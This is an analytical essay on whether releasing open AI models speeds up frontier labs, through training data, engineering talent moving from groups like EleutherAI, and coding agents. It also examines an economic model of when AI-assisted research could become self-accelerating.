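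Text from another model is also less useful for training a model to do long tasks. Suppose a model learns by imitating a stronger one and has a probability ε of departing from its example at each step. The probability of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If a model has a 1% chance of departing from its training examples at each step, the chance that it departs at least once is about 10% in a ten-step task and 63% in a hundred-step task. After a departure, the model is in a situation its training examples may not have covered. Taboga explains that reinforcement learning helps because the model practises on the situations its own mistakes create.

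Developers therefore need not only text for a model to imitate, but also realistic tasks and simulated environments for it to practise in. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that these tasks and environments have become the most important part of training coding agents, and that they are much easier to hide than a model's answers. Moonshot published the platform it used to run such tasks for K3. A leading company could benefit from a good set of released tasks even if the model released with them were weaker than its own. There is no public evidence that any leading closed developer depends on released tasks or on text written by open models.

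## Does release add to the supply of engineering skill?

Engineering talent is the third input in EleutherAI's argument, alongside compute and data. Several people who built open models or public training code now work at OpenAI or Microsoft. But few such cases are documented, and the leading companies roughly doubled or tripled their staff every year from 2023 to 2025. A released model can also do engineering work by writing and testing code, but the leading companies have stronger models for that, so a released one mainly helps other developers.

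### What EleutherAI's volunteers learned

Most of EleutherAI's early members came from outside machine learning. Phang and colleagues describe software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and report anecdotally that a few people with very little background in computer science became core contributors or project leaders within weeks. The group also had trouble keeping volunteers, many of whom lost interest or delivered their work late.

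The volunteers who trained GPT-NeoX-20B learned things that papers rarely cover. According to EleutherAI's history of the project, they spent two weeks getting the network between the chips to work properly. They had also forgotten to plan enough storage for the checkpoints, so someone had to move the files by hand, and the run crashed more than once because nobody had. When they tested models, they found that scoring the full text of a multiple-choice answer instead of its letter could raise a result as much as increasing the model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion weights.

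People learned these lessons by taking part in large training runs. Someone who downloads the finished weights can learn to run, adapt and study a model, but not how to keep such a run going.

Released weights did start at least one career, though. Wes Brown, who had a background in high-performance computing, was looking for software that writes stories and tried GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI model with 2.7 billion weights. He later worked on NovelAI, a product that used EleutherAI's models, and then helped set up the network for training GPT-NeoX-20B. He says this led to a career in machine learning infrastructure.

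Others mainly gained contacts. In EleutherAI's retrospective (2021), Shivanshu Purohit wrote that he found his first stable job largely thanks to friends he made in the group.

### Where people went next

EleutherAI soon lost many of the people it had trained. Its history describes an "exodus of former leaders" in 2022, and says the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free. In a shorter post, EleutherAI names Conjecture, CarperAI and MedARC as organisations that its members had left to start.

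OpenAI gained another recruit from a competition to train a small model as quickly as possible. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, had published nanoGPT, a simple program for training such models. Keller Jordan and others built on nanoGPT to create Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's weights at each training step). Jordan is now a researcher at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), though it is unclear how much Muon had to do with his hiring.

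In 2026, Microsoft hired three senior researchers from the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the Olmo models, as The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports. One of them, Ali Farhadi, now leads a team building Microsoft's own frontier models, according to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026).

| People | Open work | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy and Sid Black | Co-founded EleutherAI | Conjecture, an AI safety company |
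| Louis Castricato | Learning from human preferences | CarperAI, which made tools for that technique |
| Tanishq Abraham | EleutherAI member | MedARC, which works on medical AI |
| Ben Wang | Co-developed GPT-J | OpenAI, to work on language models |
| Leo Gao | Co-founded EleutherAI | OpenAI, to work on alignment |
| Most of EleutherAI's image-model researchers | Generating images from text | Stability AI |
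| Keller Jordan | Co-developed Muon | OpenAI |
| Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna | Led or worked at the Allen Institute for AI | Microsoft's Superintelligence team |

These moves show that open projects can supply people to frontier companies, but not how much difference that made. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna also held university posts, and Microsoft could have recruited them even if they had never released a model. The Decoder links their departure partly to funding, since the institute's main backer now prefers applied AI to expensive model development. Release is more likely to have mattered for Wang and Jordan, who both made their names with public code. But OpenAI could presumably have hired other good engineers instead.

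The nanoGPT competition is also evidence for the value of publishing code rather than weights, because contestants train the model from scratch. The record training time has fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2, according to the blogger varunneal, who adds that developers have used the Muon optimizer for large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* says that many of the improvements behind one stretch of this progress had appeared only in the competition's code. An engineer who read that code could therefore learn techniques that no paper described.

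### Open projects are small beside the companies

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A company that starts a year with 1,000 people and grows 2.5-fold hires at least 1,500 that year. EleutherAI's website lists 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. If all of them joined that company, they would make up less than 2% of its new staff.

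This comparison has two weaknesses. First, company totals include lawyers and salespeople, and someone who has already trained a large model may contribute far more than an average new employee. Second, EleutherAI is only a small part of the open community. Thousands of students and engineers may have learned from public code and models without joining a project, and nobody seems to have counted how many of them frontier companies later hired. A survey asking new research staff where they learned to train models would be much better evidence than a list of well-known names.

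Experienced people make a bigger difference to a new developer. Cottier estimates that a well-funded team of four might have been enough to reproduce GPT-3 in 2022. An open project that trains a few dozen people could therefore supply several new developers with the skills they need. Stability AI, which hired most of EleutherAI's image-model researchers, also helped fund the group when it became a non-profit institute, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*.

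### Coding agents inside the laboratories

AI models now do much of the engineering at the companies that make them. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Each engineer merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

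These figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to produce the ratings. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since engineers may merge more code because it has become easier to write.

OpenAI has made similar claims. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI's 81-page report on that model does not mention this contribution.

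Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. An influential study from early 2025 had found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

### When extra research labour speeds up progress

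Cunningham and colleagues built an economic model of how progress in AI research affects further progress. They start with a standard theory of innovation, in which the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers and on what is already known. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, or harder if researchers have already found the easy ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more research.

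They then add AI. Better methods make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better methods. The question is whether this loop could produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. In the model, this happens when

r × p × k > 1.

- r is the return to research, the growth rate of methods divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines human researchers, AI agents and the compute used for experiments.
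- p is the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one ECI point.
- k is the number of ECI points gained when methods become 2.7 times as efficient (an increase of 1 in the natural logarithm).

Cunningham and colleagues assume that methods and research effort both grow threefold a year, so r is 1. They estimate k at about 6.5 from the relationship between compute and ECI scores. The loop can sustain an acceleration only if p is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. An AI company would have to become about 15% more productive at research with each additional ECI point.

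To estimate p, they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude improved by 16 points between February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. This gives

p = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09.

The product r × p × k is then about 0.56, so they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough". They add that the loops appear to be getting stronger and could soon pass the threshold.

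The conclusion depends on how fast methods improve. If they improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, r is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold for p falls to about 0.07. Anthropic's figure would then meet that threshold. But the figure measures how much more productive people feel, and labour is only one part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That lowers p to about 0.03, well below even the 0.07 threshold.

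The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how far the engineers supplied by open projects bring the frontier forward. If they permanently increased every leading company's research staff by 1%, research effort would rise by about a third of a percent and, with r equal to 1, the efficiency of methods would eventually rise by the same amount. At the growth rates assumed earlier, this would bring the frontier forward by about half a day. Feedback from better models could roughly double that to about a day. A 10% increase in staff would bring the frontier forward by four to ten days.

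### When compute is the limit

That calculation assumes extra researchers are useful even if a company has no more compute for experiments. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of researcher time and compute, and researchers already wait for chips, hiring more researchers achieves nothing. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, so this could be a serious limit. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

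Agents also need compute to run, and they may help with only some parts of the work. If two stages of training each use half the compute, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls by 45%. Even if that stage needed no compute at all, the total would fall by only half. Further progress would then depend on the other stage, which might require judgment that agents lack.

Some evidence of this limit comes from the nanoGPT competition. Participants estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. Agents found the first improvements for less money, but in METR's test, which was a single run, they made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents to work on a version of the competition that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Claude Opus kept stopping, and OpenAI's Codex sometimes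 spent hours adjusting the same few settings. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company nevertheless reports that its agents beat the human baseline.

### Agents that can do the engineering but not the research

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two research questions that, unlike speeding up a small training run, have no clear score. They took the questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it was prepared for.

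For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own usage and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed Claude's papers as if they had been submitted to the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote code that reproduced their results. The only technical obstacle that needed human help was a bug in the software running the agents. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered the question beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

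The agents failed because of poor judgment. They started with ideas much like those of the original authors, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

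Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them more critical. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the failures were not unique to Claude. But companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

It is also unclear how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some progress may consist of improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well. If most progress is of that kind, agents that are good at engineering could speed it up a lot despite their poor judgment.

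### Whom a released agent helps

Anthropic and OpenAI can use their own newest models before anyone else, so they have little reason to use a weaker open model for engineering. A released model adds to their supply of engineering labour only if it is better at some task or much cheaper to run. This is possible in coding, where Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on one public test, though open models usually lag further behind closed models on private tests than on public ones.

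Less is known about how well open models do research. Kirgis and colleagues used only closed models as agents. If open models lag closed ones by several months in research, as they do elsewhere, the best open models in late 2026 may be about as good as the agents in that study. They could do most of the engineering for a small laboratory, but people would still need to choose the questions and decide when to give up on an approach.

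A small laboratory could pay for a closed model instead, so release helps it only to the extent that an open model is better for its purposes. Open models cost less and can be freely retrained, which matters most to followers, universities and independent researchers. A group with few chips will gain less, because it must divide them between running agents and running the experiments the agents propose.

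Smaller released models give agents something to experiment on. The agent studying personas repeated one of its findings on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using about seven hours of chip time for each repetition, and then on Llama 3. Outside groups depend on such releases for this kind of experiment, but a frontier company could have used its own small models.

The leading companies could still benefit if outsiders used open agents to produce more good ideas. But they would first have to find those ideas, and agents can write weak papers much faster than experts can check them. Conference reviews are already an unreliable guide to which papers are good. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. More engineering labour outside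 the leading companies will therefore probably increase the number of experiments much faster than the number of results those companies can use.
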